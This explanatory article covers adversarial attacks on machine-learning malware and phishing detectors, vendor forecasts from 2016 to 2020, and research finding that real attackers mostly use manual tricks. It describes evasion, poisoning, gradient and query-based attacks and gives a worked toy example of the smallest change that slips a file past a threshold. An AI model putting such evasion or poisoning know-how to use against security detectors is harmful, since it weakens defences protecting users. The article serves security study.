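# Forecasts of adversarial attacks on machine-learning security defenses, and how rarely attackers used them

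## How machine-learning detectors work and how they can be attacked

A machine-learning detector is a model trained on examples labeled malicious or benign to classify new files, messages, web pages or network flows. Security companies build these detectors into antivirus programs, mail filters, browsers and network monitors. In an adversarial attack, an attacker tries to make the detector make a mistake, either by altering a malicious input until the detector classifies it as benign or by corrupting its training data.

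Researchers have shown many such attacks in the laboratory, and from about 2016 they and security vendors expected criminals to adopt the same methods. Investigators have since documented few cases of real attackers using them against real targets. How much this record counts against the forecasts depends on how one defines an adversarial attack, and that is hard to settle without knowing how a detector classifies its input.

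### From a file to a verdict

A model computes with numbers, so other software first converts each object into a fixed-length list of numbers, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of more than 3.2 million files, uses a public method that reduces each Windows program to 2,568 numbers. Some record the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, and the entropy, a measure of how random the bytes look. Others come from the headers that Windows reads when it loads the program, from the digital signature, and from a search for 76 informative strings or string patterns. Another 88 track errors and warnings from parsing the file. These are useful because many malicious programs do not parse cleanly, especially after packing, which means compressing or encrypting a program so that its real code appears only when it runs.

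All of these are static features, which software reads from the file without running it. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, also describe dynamic features, which come from running the program in an isolated environment and recording its system calls, file changes and network traffic. For a network flow, the features might be durations, packet counts and byte counts. For a web page, they may come from an image of the page. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes a commercial phishing detector that combines several models, each analysing a different aspect of the page's image, and passes doubtful cases to human analysts.

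The model then combines the features into a single score. The product blocks any object that scores at or above a threshold chosen by the vendor and lets the rest pass. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless files, a company with a million harmless files gets 10,000 false alarms. At 0.1% it still gets 1,000. Vendors therefore have a strong reason to set the threshold high, but a high threshold lets more malware through. It also makes evasion easier, because an attacker only needs a score just below the threshold, even if that score is still suspicious.

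The labels used to train a detector may come from other detectors. Joyce and colleagues took theirs from VirusTotal, a service that runs files uploaded by the public through about 70 antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious if at least five unrelated products detected it, and benign if none did on a re-scan at least 30 days after the first upload.

### Why vendors put learned models beside signatures

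The older detection method uses signatures. An analyst extracts a hash or a characteristic pattern from a captured piece of malware and adds it to a database, and the antivirus program checks every new file against that database. Park and Yener point out that this defends only against attacks that somebody has already caught. If a malware author repacks the program or shuffles its code, the old signature may no longer match the new file.

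In the mid-2010s, vendors began to sell machine-learning models as the answer to this problem, because a model can score a file that no analyst has examined. *A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam, 2021) lists Windows Defender, Avast, Deep Instinct and Cylance among the engines powered by machine learning. But vendors also kept using signatures. Joyce and colleagues describe the products on VirusTotal as combining signatures for known threats with heuristics (hand-written rules about suspicious traits) and machine learning for new or altered ones.

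Even this mix of defenses misses some malware. The same benchmark includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the products detected at first, but that enough of them detected a month or more later for the files to be labeled malicious. Learned models also do worse on malware newer than their training data, so vendors have to keep retraining them on fresh samples, some of which come directly or indirectly from the attackers.

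### Evasion, poisoning and what the attacker knows

An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that a trained detector lets it through. The altered input is an adversarial example, which is any input deliberately changed so that a model misclassifies it. The usual definition comes from image recognition. Park and Yener write it as x′ = x + δ with f(x′) ≠ f(x), where f is the classifier and δ is a change too small for a human viewer to notice.

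Malware needs a different side condition. Nobody admires the bytes of a program, so the change can be large and ugly, but the program must still run and still do its damage. For a security detector with threshold t, the attacker's problem is:

*find a change d such that score(x + d) < t, and x + d still does its job.*

The second condition is easy to meet for images, because any pixel value gives a valid picture, but harder for programs. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018) note in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection* that neighbouring bytes depend on one another, so an arbitrary change can break the malicious function or stop the file from loading. An attacker who finds a list of numbers that scores well (a solution in feature space) must still build a working file that produces those numbers (a solution in problem space).

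How the attacker looks for d depends on his access to the model. With white-box access, he knows the model's internals and can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each feature changes. With black-box access, he can only submit inputs and see the output, which may be a score or just "blocked" or "allowed". Even so, NIST reports that recent techniques typically fool a classifier with fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge of its internals, and try the result on the real target. How well this works depends on transferability, the degree to which an input that fools one model also fools another. Researchers use the term gray-box for the range of partial knowledge between white-box and black-box.

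A poisoning attack happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the detector's training data so that the finished detector makes the errors he wants. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, retrained a malware classifier on data in which 0.5% of the samples were mislabeled adversarial malware. The share of adversarial malware samples that got past the classifier rose from 26.1% to 92.8%. However, they put the mislabeled samples directly into the training set, which an outsider can rarely do.

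NIST singles out malware classification as a field where attackers can submit samples to threat intelligence platforms, while the labels come from antivirus signatures or other external methods. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) assumes an attacker who sends modified files to a labelling service and sees which labels come back, but knows nothing about the detectors that other companies will train on the result. The attacker may want to get malware past those detectors or to have a competitor's harmless program blocked. Aryal and colleagues say that poisoning received less scrutiny than evasion because people thought attackers were unlikely to reach the training data. That assumption looks a little too optimistic, given that the labels come from external sources.

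### A toy detector

The following detector is an invention for illustration, with three features where a real one has thousands. It adds 2.0 to the score if the file has a packed section and 1.5 if the file imports a suspicious function (asks Windows for a capability that malware often uses). It subtracts 0.1 for each string that commonly occurs in benign software. The product blocks anything that scores 2.0 or more:

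*score = 2.0 × (packed section) + 1.5 × (suspicious import) − 0.1 × (number of benign strings)*

A malicious file with a packed section, the suspicious import and no benign strings scores 3.5, so the product blocks it. The file's author has a few options.

| Change to the file | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | Blocked |
| Remove the packing | 1.5 | Passes, but signature scanners can now read the code |
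| Remove the import | 2.0 | Blocked, and the program no longer works |
| Add 15 benign strings | 2.0 | Blocked, just |
| Add 16 benign strings | 1.9 | Passes, and the program works as before |

Suppose the author has white-box access. In a linear model the gradient is the list of weights, here 2.0, 1.5 and −0.1. The two large weights belong to features he wants to keep. The small one belongs to strings he can add freely, and because it is negative, each added string lowers the score. If he adds n strings, he needs 3.5 − 0.1n < 2.0, so n must exceed 15. The smallest change that works is therefore 16 strings, and the resulting file is a simple case of an optimized adversarial example.

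A different author who knows nothing about gradients might guess that the scanner is less likely to flag files that resemble ordinary software, and paste in text from an ordinary program. If the text contains 20 of the right strings, his file scores 1.5 and passes. An author with black-box access can also succeed by trying 1 string, then 2, 4, 8 and 16, and his file passes on the fifth attempt.

Another vendor's detector might subtract only 0.08 per string. The 16 strings would then lower the score only to 2.22, and the file would stay blocked, so the attack would have failed to transfer. Alternatively, the attacker could leave the file alone and poison the training data with harmless packed programs until retraining cuts the weight on packing from 2.0 to 0.4. The original file would then score 1.9 and pass.

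Guessing works well against the toy model because every benign string helps and an attacker can add any number of them. Real models vary a great deal in how vulnerable they are to guessing. Suciu and colleagues tested MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program. They took 400 malware files that the network had classified correctly and added up to 10,000 bytes to the end of each, where extra bytes do not affect how the program runs. On a version that they had trained on 12.5 million programs, random bytes never worked. Bytes copied from the start of benign programs, which is roughly the guesser's method, worked 1% of the time, and bytes chosen with the gradient worked 71% of the time.

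Against that network, optimization helped a lot and guessing hardly at all. But against a small version trained on fewer than 9,000 files, copied benign bytes succeeded in 9% of cases and gradient-chosen bytes in only 1%. These results cover one architecture and one place to put the changes, so they may not generalize. They do show that the advantage of an optimized attack over a simple guess has to be measured for each model.

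### Three classes of attack

How the author obtained the 16 strings in the toy file matters a good deal for judging the forecasts, although it doesn't change how the strings look.

An *optimized attack* is evasion or poisoning that an algorithm computes, using the model's gradients or many automated queries. Most of the academic literature is about optimized attacks. The white-box author above carried one out, and automating the trial-and-error search would also count as one.

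A *model-aware manual attack* is a change that an attacker makes by hand or by guesswork because he believes he has to get past a learned model. This category includes the author with the hunch and the phishers NIST mentions, who cropped, masked or blurred images to evade an image classifier. It usually also includes prompt injection, which is text planted in a sample so that a language model takes it for an instruction.

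*Generic evasion* hides malicious code in ways that do not depend on whether the detector uses machine learning. Packing is the standard example, since it hides the real code from any scanner that reads the file without running it. A learned detector may treat packing as a sign that a file is malicious, as the toy detector does, but malware authors use packing to evade scanners of every kind.

These kinds of attack can be hard to tell apart. Suppose another author pads his file with ordinary text only to change its hash and escape a signature. If the padding contains 16 benign strings, the file also evades the toy detector, even though he doesn't know the detector exists. His file could be identical to the white-box author's. Without the attacker's tools or queries, an investigator can't tell whether the evasion was optimized, guessed or accidental, unless the pattern of changes reveals it.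 Some optimized attacks may therefore have gone unrecognized among the cruder ones, but that possibility alone isn't evidence that they occurred.

ATLAS, the most widely used public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, makes a similar distinction. The non-profit research organization MITRE maintains it and grades each technique by the evidence behind it. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) defines the grades: "Feasible" for a technique that works in a research setting, "Demonstrated" for one that has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack by friendly testers) or on a realistic system, and "Realized" for one that a threat actor has used in a real incident. In the July 2026 release, MITRE ATLAS (2026) grades white-box optimization, black-box optimization and transfer from a substitute model as Demonstrated. It grades manual modification, where the attacker alters whatever they suspect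 the model relies on, as Realized. The grades reflect only known cases, so a technique with a lower grade may still have been used in an incident that MITRE has not recorded.

All of those techniques fall under one parent entry, "Craft Adversarial Data", which is graded Realized. The entries below it show that people made changes by hand in the documented incidents, and that only researchers and testers still use the algorithms. Someone who reads only the parent entry will miss this distinction and conclude that attackers already use adversarial attacks in general.

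Whether the forecasts came true also depends on what counts as an adversarial attack. If only optimized attacks count, the expected wave has so far mostly failed to appear. Under a broader definition that includes manual attacks informed by knowledge of the model, real attackers have been doing this for years. If generic evasion counts as well, the forecasts are trivially true, because malware authors were packing their programs long before vendors had any learned models.

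## The case for expecting adversarial attacks, 2016 to 2020

Most of the forecasts come from security companies, which publish lists of predictions every autumn for the year ahead. The lists are partly marketing, and they rarely give a prediction more than a few paragraphs. But in 2018 there were good reasons to think that criminals would soon be attacking machine-learning detectors.

### Why the forecasts looked reasonable

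Attackers had adapted to earlier defenses. The antivirus company McAfee wrote in its threat predictions for 2018 that whenever defenders introduce something new, attackers try to learn all they can about it. They had done this for years with signatures and with reputation systems, which judge a file or web address by its past record, and McAfee expected them to do the same with machine-learning models.

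Attackers also had the means. McAfee wrote that they could learn about a model by probing the product from outside, reading the published research, or exploiting an insider. An attacker who had built a good enough copy of the model could then use it to develop attacks on the original. Microsoft later noted that academics had been warning about attacks on machine learning since 2004, and by the late 2010s anyone could download research detectors and code for attacking them. Some published attacks had high success rates, such as the 71% that Suciu and colleagues reached.

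The potential gain also looked large because a vendor ships the same model to many customers. If an attacker spends $5,000 finding a change that gets malware past a product on a million computers, the change costs half a cent per computer. It may also work for more than one piece of malware. In the toy detector, the same 16 benign strings get any file with a starting score of 3.5 past the model until the vendor retrains it.

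In 2019 two researchers showed at the DerbyCon security conference how to extract training data from Proofpoint's commercial email security system and build a test platform from it, according to Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems*. An attacker could use such a platform to try out emails until he found some that the real filter would miss. McAfee had described much the same sequence two years earlier, in which an attacker maps the model, copies it and then gets past it.

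Fortinet (2018), which sells network security equipment, added that criminals judge a method by how well it works and how much effort it takes to develop and run. It argued that if machine learning makes the old methods fail more often, some criminals will move to new ones.

The argument from cost is the weakest part of the case because it depends on the old methods becoming unprofitable. An attacker who still gets enough malware through by repacking it has little reason to study a defender's model. Fortinet noted in the same release that one of the easiest ways to get more out of an existing attack, and possibly evade detection, was a minor change such as a new IP address. Attackers might therefore not bother with adversarial attacks even if the forecasters were right that they could carry them out.

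### The vendors' predictions for 2018 and 2019

In the last week of November 2017, McAfee predicted that attackers would step up their efforts during 2018 to discover and disrupt the models that defenders used, according to Datanami's *Machine Learning ‘Arms Race’ Ahead, McAfee Warns* (2017). Once attackers had a reasonable copy of a model, they would try to evade it or damage it. A poisoned model might let the attacker's malware through, or it might block everything, which would make it worthless to the customer. The prediction was specific about the method, but McAfee gave no figure for how often attackers were already using it, so nobody could later say whether its use had increased.

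McAfee also predicted that at some point in 2018 researchers would reverse engineer an attack and show that some form of machine learning had driven it. A single published case could confirm this, but it might not show whether anyone was evading or poisoning detectors, because attackers can use machine learning without attacking a detector. For example, a criminal could have a model write his phishing emails.

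Other vendors also grouped attacks on machine learning with attacks that use it. Engineering News' *AI opens new cyberattack front, but could also bolster defences* reported that Trend Micro, a Japanese security company, expected attackers to use machine learning and blockchain in 2018 to expand their evasion techniques. That prediction covers evasion of any defense, whether or not it uses machine learning. A year later, Symantec's *Cyber Security Predictions* (2018) put attackers who exploit AI systems and attackers who use AI to help their attacks under one heading.

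Symantec's reasoning was about business software in general. Companies were putting AI into many of their operations, the systems held a lot of data, and researchers worried that malicious input could corrupt the systems' logic. Symantec compared this to the internet 20 years earlier, which quickly attracted criminals, especially once people began to shop there. The comparison is fair, but it fits a system that holds credit card numbers better than it fits a malware scanner. Symantec listed machine-learning threat detection among the good news. Its dated claim was only that the fragility of some AI technologies would become a growing concern in 2019, which could be true even if no attacks occurred.

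Fortinet came closest to describing an attack on a security product. In its forecast for "2019 and beyond", released on 15 November 2018, it predicted that criminals would interfere with how security devices learn and would be able to train a device to skip patches, ignore certain applications or behaviors, or leave certain traffic out of its logs.

Fortinet did not explain how, but it mentioned devices that learn a baseline of normal behavior. If such a device learns by watching a network, an intruder already on that network can supply some of the data it learns from, without access to the vendor's central training set. But the intruder must get in first, and by then he may have simpler ways to hide. The prediction has no deadline, and because it concerns what criminals "will be able to" do, it could come true without anyone carrying out the attack.

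### Gartner's 30 percent

The numerical forecast came from Gartner, a research firm that advises companies on technology. In October 2019, at a symposium in Orlando for more than 9,000 chief information officers and other IT leaders, Gartner presented its ten strategic technology trends for 2020. One was "AI security". The press release, Gartner (2019), gives no percentage but lists three tasks under that heading: protecting AI systems, using AI for defense, and anticipating how attackers will use AI.

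In its e-book *Top 10 Strategic Technology Trends for 2020* (2020), Gartner predicted that through 2022, "30% of all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial samples against AI-powered systems. The e-book does not define an AI cyberattack or explain where the 30% comes from. The figure looks more like a round guess than a calculation, because it appears in three of the e-book's ten predictions, one for each trend. The other two are that 30% of IT organizations will have policies on employees who bring their own bodily enhancements to work, and that "over 30%" of warehouse workers will have robots to help them.

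Gartner's sentence doesn't define "AI cyberattack", so it can be read in two very different ways. If the term means an attack *on* an AI system, then poisoning, model theft and adversarial samples are the obvious methods, and 30% is if anything a low figure. If it means an attack carried out *with* AI, then Gartner expected nearly a third of such attackers to turn their AI against other AI systems, which is a much bolder claim. The only example on the same page is a phishing email that uses machine learning to imitate the victim's mother, which slightly favors the second reading.

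David Cearley, the Gartner analyst who edited the e-book, left out the word "AI" when he gave the forecast on stage. Maddox (2019), who reported on his session, quotes him as saying that "by 2022, 30% of all cyberattacks" would use such methods. The omission makes the forecast much larger. If 1,000 out of a million cyberattacks involved AI, the e-book's version would mean 300 attacks of this kind, and the stage version would mean 300,000.

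### Those who expected something else

Some people close to the research expected less. Ram Shankar Siva Kumar had put "invest in adversarial machine learning" on his lists of trends for 2016 and 2017 because research activity was rising so fast. He wrote the 2018 list, O'Reilly's *4 trends in security data science for 2018*, with Hyrum Anderson, then at the security company Endgame. They expected criminals to start using machine learning for phishing and for getting past CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, but they did not think 2018 would necessarily bring evidence of sophisticated attacks on malware models in the wild. "That's still research," they wrote, and "there are still easier methods for attackers."

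They had two reasons. Breaches at the time were "often more embarrassing than sophisticated", and even skilled attackers could rely on holes their victims had not patched. The laboratory results were also mixed. Researchers had used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to find weaknesses in newer antivirus products, but only "at very modest rates". Siva Kumar and Anderson expected that method to take another one to two years to produce anything interesting for attackers or defenders.

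Trend Micro's forecast for 2019 is a more direct alternative to McAfee's because it starts from the same premise, that criminals would react to machine learning. Trend Micro expected them to react by "blending in", and in particular by "living off the land", which means using ordinary tools in ways their makers did not intend. An attacker who uses a legitimate administration tool may never need to put a malicious file on the machine, so a file detector may have nothing to score. This counts as generic evasion even when attackers adopt it because of machine learning.

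Trend Micro applied the same logic to software flaws. It predicted that 99.99% of attacks through such flaws would still use ones that were already known. Attackers would keep using flaws that had had patches available for weeks or months, because many companies are slow to install them. Trend Micro and Fortinet each concluded that customers needed more of the kind of product it sold, so a commercial motive does not explain why the two companies disagreed.

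### The Adversarial ML Threat Matrix

On 22 October 2020, a year after Gartner's symposium, Microsoft and MITRE launched the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, the catalogue that later became ATLAS. Eleven other organizations took part, including IBM, Nvidia, Bosch and Airbus. The matrix followed the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of techniques for attacking ordinary computer networks, because Microsoft wanted security analysts to be able to use it without learning a new system. Microsoft considered dealing with attacks on machine learning to be as much a job for security analysts as for machine-learning researchers.

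Microsoft's announcement gave three reasons why companies should care. It quoted Gartner's prediction in the e-book's wording, reported "a notable increase in attacks on commercial ML systems" over the previous four years, and cited a Microsoft survey in which 25 of 28 organizations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

The claim of a notable increase would be the strongest of these, since Microsoft sees a great many attacks, but the announcement has no numbers to support it and no information about who the attackers were. Its examples of an "uptick" are the first entry for a machine-learning component in CVE, the public register of software vulnerabilities, and a first warning from the CERT team at Carnegie Mellon University. Both show that someone had found a weakness, but not that criminals had used it. "Commercial ML systems" also covers much more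 than malware and phishing detectors.

The survey comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), which describes interviews with 18 large organizations and 10 small or medium-sized ones. Of the 28, 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. All had relatively mature investments in machine learning, though only two built their systems from scratch. The sample excludes startups and, according to the paper, may not represent companies in general. More importantly for the forecasts, the survey measured how prepared these organizations were, not how often anyone attacked them.

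Microsoft also found that security analysts generally regarded attacks on machine learning as a futuristic concern, and called this "marked cognitive dissonance". One could also read the analysts' view as a forecast from people who deal with real attacks every day.

MITRE began its introduction to the project by noting that, in the previous three years, people had tricked or misled machine-learning systems at Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla. It linked to a news story for each: fake images that confused an image recognizer, chirping birds that could hide commands to the Alexa voice assistant, the chatbot Tay, and stickers on a road that steered a Tesla toward the oncoming lane. These are real weaknesses, but none of the four systems is a security detector.

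Microsoft described the matrix as "grounded in real attacks", which in practice meant the case studies listed by MITRE. These include the Proofpoint demonstration, an exercise by Microsoft's red team, the experience of a team at Bosch, a copy that someone made of the language model GPT-2, and a configuration error at Clearview AI, a face recognition company. Dark Reading describes an intruder who gained access to some of Clearview's infrastructure and could have polluted its data, but does not report that he did.

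The clearest case of hostile outsiders manipulating a model is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Users taught it to post offensive messages within 24 hours. Help Net Security's *A new threat matrix outlines attacks against machine learning systems* fairly describes the people behind the cases as researchers, red teams and online mobs.

Charles Clancy, who ran MITRE Labs, was cautious in describing the threat even as MITRE launched the matrix. "Typically, AI isn’t the first avenue for our adversaries," he told Dark Reading, referring particularly to critical infrastructure.

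The table lists the forecasts by date, along with statements from people who expected something else. The last column shows only whether anyone could have checked each one.

| Who and when | What they expected | Deadline | Could anyone check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, November 2017 | Attackers "expand their efforts to discover and disrupt" defenders' models | End of 2018 | Hardly, without a starting figure |
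| McAfee, November 2017 | Researchers find an attack "driven by some form of machine learning" | End of 2018 | Yes, one published case would be enough |
| Trend Micro for 2018, in Engineering News | Attackers use machine learning and blockchain to "expand their evasion techniques" | End of 2018 | Hardly, without a starting figure |
| Siva Kumar and Anderson for 2018, in O'Reilly | Not necessarily any evidence yet of "sophisticated methods to subvert" malware models | End of 2018 | Partly, since "not necessarily" leaves room for a case |
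| Symantec for 2019, in *Cyber Security Predictions* | Fragility of some AI becomes "a growing concern" | End of 2019 | No, concern is not an attack |
| Fortinet, November 2018 | Criminals "will be able to train devices or systems" to ignore them | None | Hardly, it describes an ability |
| Trend Micro for 2019 | Criminals "use more malicious tactics to 'blend in'" | End of 2019 | Partly, from incident reports |
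| Cearley, October 2019, in Maddox | Such methods used in "30% of all cyberattacks" | "By 2022" | Roughly, since a share that large would be hard to miss |
| Gartner's e-book for 2020 | Such methods used in "30% of all AI cyberattacks" | End of 2022 | No, it does not define the attacks to count |
| Clancy, 2020, in Dark Reading | AI "isn't the first avenue" for attackers | None | Partly, though it describes the present |

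### How the 30 percent changed in later articles

The matrix project began with two very different versions of Gartner's forecast. Microsoft's announcement referred to "AI cyberattacks", as the e-book had. MITRE's introduction gave a broader version, "30% of cyberattacks by 2022", and linked to a Gartner document. Cearley had earlier said much the same as MITRE on stage in Orlando, and a later MITRE revision of the text kept the broader version.

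News reports of the launch stayed close to Microsoft's wording. VentureBeat's *Microsoft and MITRE release framework to help fend off adversarial AI attacks* kept both "through 2022" and "AI cyberattacks". The Hacker News (2020) kept "AI" but changed "through 2022" to "by 2022", which could make the deadline up to a year earlier.

The broader version then spread without MITRE's name on it. In *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, Hiter (2021) wrote on the trade site CIO Insight that Gartner predicted "30% of all cyberattacks" would involve data poisoning or another adversarial method by 2022. She also wrote that "only a small handful" of adversarial attacks had succeeded in the real world. Both statements could be true only if attackers changed their methods very quickly. The site updated the article in February 2023, after the deadline had passed, but still presented the figure as a prediction.

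A later VentureBeat article, which cites a 2024 US intelligence assessment, restored the word "AI" but dropped the deadline, stating only that 30% of all AI cyberattacks "will" use these methods. The sentence doesn't mention Gartner, but it directly follows results from a Gartner survey in which 41% of organizations reported some kind of AI security incident, so readers could easily mistake the figure for another finding of that survey. Nothing in the article indicates that the figure is a forecast from 2019 whose deadline had already passed.

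## The case that real attackers do not use them

On 29 December 2022, two days before the deadline in Gartner's e-book, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) posted *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*. The paper argues that attackers get past machine-learning systems with simple tactics, and that security practitioners have therefore not prioritized defenses against adversarial attacks. Its six authors worked at two universities, Meta, the Norton Research Group and Robust Intelligence, an AI security company. One of them, Hyrum Anderson, had written for O'Reilly in 2018 that attackers had easier methods than fooling malware models.

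The idea came out of a July 2022 seminar on machine-learning security at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science meetings. Kathrin Grosse opened it with the results of a survey of machine-learning practitioners. When asked whether they secured their systems, some had replied, "Why do so?" During the week, people from industry kept remarking that "real attackers guess", and Apruzzese and colleagues decided to check whether this was true.

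### The incident database and the phishing detector

They began with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example or a gradient computation. This is weak evidence on its own, because an incident gets into the database only if somebody notices it and writes about it, and a malicious file that slips past a scanner seldom makes the news.

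The researchers then asked a well-known security company for data from a phishing detector in daily use. In July 2022 alone, some 9,000 samples scored so close to the line between phishing and benign that experts had to sort them by hand. The vast majority were "out of distribution", meaning they differed from anything in the training data. A phisher can cause that without knowing that a model exists, for instance by imitating a login page that the vendor never collected. The researchers attributed most of the detector's failures to "natural" changes of this sort, which its developers could not have predicted.

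Two researchers then went through 100 of the evasive pages and tried to work out how each had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reprints their counts:

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Style of the company name | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
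| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured "log in" | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tricks. Of these, 59 are changes to the logo and 41 are changes to the company name, which makes sense if the detector looks for pages that resemble a known brand. An attacker can blur a picture without an algorithm, and Apruzzese and colleagues remark that such techniques have been known for decades and still work against a modern system.

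If none of 100 pages shows signs of computation, computed pages can't have been very common. If attackers had computed 30% of all the evasive pages, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly contain some. At 3%, the chance of drawing none is about 5%, and at 1%, about 37%. The sample is therefore good evidence against widespread optimized attacks but weak evidence against occasional ones. This assumes that the researchers picked the pages at random and would have recognised a computed one, but a logo blurred by an algorithm may look just like one blurred by hand.

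The sample also leaves out the most successful evasions. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a detector of this kind works at a company it calls Sigma. Deep-learning models compare a page with the websites of known brands. If the page is identical to one of them, the detector treats it as the real site. Otherwise, the detector uses its highest confidence that the page is imitating any one brand. It labels the page phishing if that confidence is high and benign if it is low, and queues anything in between for a human operator. A phishing page that scores low therefore never reaches the queue.

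An attacker who computes the smallest change that works would still end up near the detection threshold. In the toy detector, the file with 16 added strings scored 1.9 against a threshold of 2.0, so a vendor who reviewed files near the threshold would have seen it. With 30 strings it would have scored 0.5, too low for that review.

Sigma gave Draganovic and colleagues hundreds of screenshots from late 2022, all of which its analysts had confirmed as phishing. Most were "poorly crafted" and would probably have made a human visitor suspicious. Some of the others fooled nearly everyone in a study with 126 participants. The attackers who put so little effort into the poorly crafted pages seem unlikely to have put much into evading a detection model. Some may not have considered a model at all, since a stretched logo can also result from careless web design.

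Apruzzese and colleagues also discuss Facebook's layered spam defense, an evasion competition and a review of 1,549 conference papers, but only the incident database and the phishing data bear directly on what criminals were doing.

### The case studies in ATLAS

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue collects case studies of attacks on AI systems, so it is an obvious place to look for counterexamples. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, took most of their cases from it. They dropped any case that had no other detailed source, and any in which people had done all the work by hand, such as the manipulation of the chatbot Tay. They then added some prominent papers that claimed to show practical attacks. Eight cases remained:

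| Case | Security detector? | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus product | Yes | Outsiders who disclosed the weakness |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Yes | Outsiders who disclosed the weakness |
| Leaked data and code of a face recognition service | No | Outsiders who disclosed the weakness |
| Copy of a machine-translation model | No | Academics |
| Printed patch on a hat, against face recognition | No | Academics |
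| Sound that fools speaker verification | No | Academics |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | No | Microsoft, according to Google |
| Deepfakes at a Chinese government tax office | No | Criminals, who took $77 million |

Two of the eight cases on the list concern a security detector, and neither was a known crime. Raff and colleagues class both as third-party disclosures, meaning that a real attacker would have had the ability and a reason to do the same, but it may not be confirmed that one did. In the one clear crime on the list, attackers used faked faces to get past an identity check.

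Raff and colleagues removed handmade attacks, so these eight can't show how common those attacks are. Few attacks remained after the removal, which fits the grades that ATLAS gives to manual and optimized techniques.

### What practitioners report

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry, of whom 201 answered every question. They mainly asked whether an outsider would have the access that published attacks need. An earlier questionnaire by Grosse had found few security incidents, though these included both poisoning and evasion.

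For white-box evasion, an outsider needs the model itself and a way to submit inputs to it. Only 4.1% of respondents gave outsiders both. The share rose to 34.6% when Grosse and colleagues counted black-box conditions, which don't require having the model. For poisoning, 71.6% said outsiders could not access their training data, and 6.6% said it was public. But many of the companies that kept their data closed had taken part of it from public sources, where someone could tamper with it before the companies collected it.

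Limits on queries can also stop these attacks. Of the black-box attacks that Grosse and colleagues compared with their survey, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Another 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% set no limit. An attack that takes 500 queries would therefore fail against most of these systems but work against those with no limit.

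Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small share of exposed systems may help explain why so few incidents are known. This explanation is weaker for security detectors. Only 13.7% of the respondents' companies, or about 37 of the 271, were in cybersecurity, while others were in fields such as healthcare and the car industry. A company that sells antivirus software to the public can't keep its model on its own servers as a hospital can, because it has to give its product to anyone who pays, including attackers.

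The researchers also asked practitioners how likely they were to notice an attack, on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers were spread around 50, with a quarter below about 25 and a quarter above about 75, and the researchers concluded that they were too uninformative to use. The answers therefore don't show whether practitioners would notice an attack, and a practitioner who reports none may have been attacked without noticing.

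Surveys that report large numbers of "AI attacks" don't measure how often attackers evade or poison security detectors. In the Gartner survey that VentureBeat reported, 41% of organizations had had some kind of AI security incident. Such surveys count organizations, so a company with one incident counts the same as a company with a thousand. They also cover AI systems of every kind, most of which are not security detectors. And a broad word like "incident" can include leaked data, a stolen password for an AI service or a deepfake phone call, none of which involves evading or poisoning a model. The tax office fraud would rightly count as an attack on an AI system, but it isn't evidence of attacks on malware scanners.

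The errors can also make a survey's figure too high or too low. A company will report that an employee pasted confidential files into a chatbot, but it won't report a phishing email that got past its mail filter using an image computed to evade it, because it doesn't know that happened. The figure could therefore be high even if there were no adversarial attacks on detectors, or low even if there were many.

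### Why malware authors have no use for small changes

Four years before the phishing study, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, had argued that researchers were studying a contest in which no real attacker took part. The authors, most of them at Google, surveyed the literature on defenses and found that well over fifty papers used much the same rules. The attacker receives an input x, drawn at random from the data, and may add a change δ to it as long as the change stays small:

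*choose δ to maximize L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε*

Here y is the correct label, L measures how wrong the model is about it, and ε is the largest change allowed. The limit comes from image recognition. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product where an attacker would need the altered input to be indistinguishable from the original, and could not find a compelling one. In the literature's favourite example, an attacker subtly alters a stop sign to fool a self-driving car. They pointed out that the attacker could just knock the sign over.

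At least two papers had applied these rules to malware, measuring the size of a change by the number of features the attacker alters. A defense of this kind might guarantee the right verdict as long as no more than ten features change. But a malware author doesn't start from a random file in the vendor's training set, and has no reason to stop at ten features. He can rewrite the whole program as long as it still delivers its payload. Gilmer and colleagues observe that sophisticated malware authors already produced viruses with encrypted payloads and randomized decryption routines, so that every copy looked different. These changes are huge in feature space, but they don't impair the virus.

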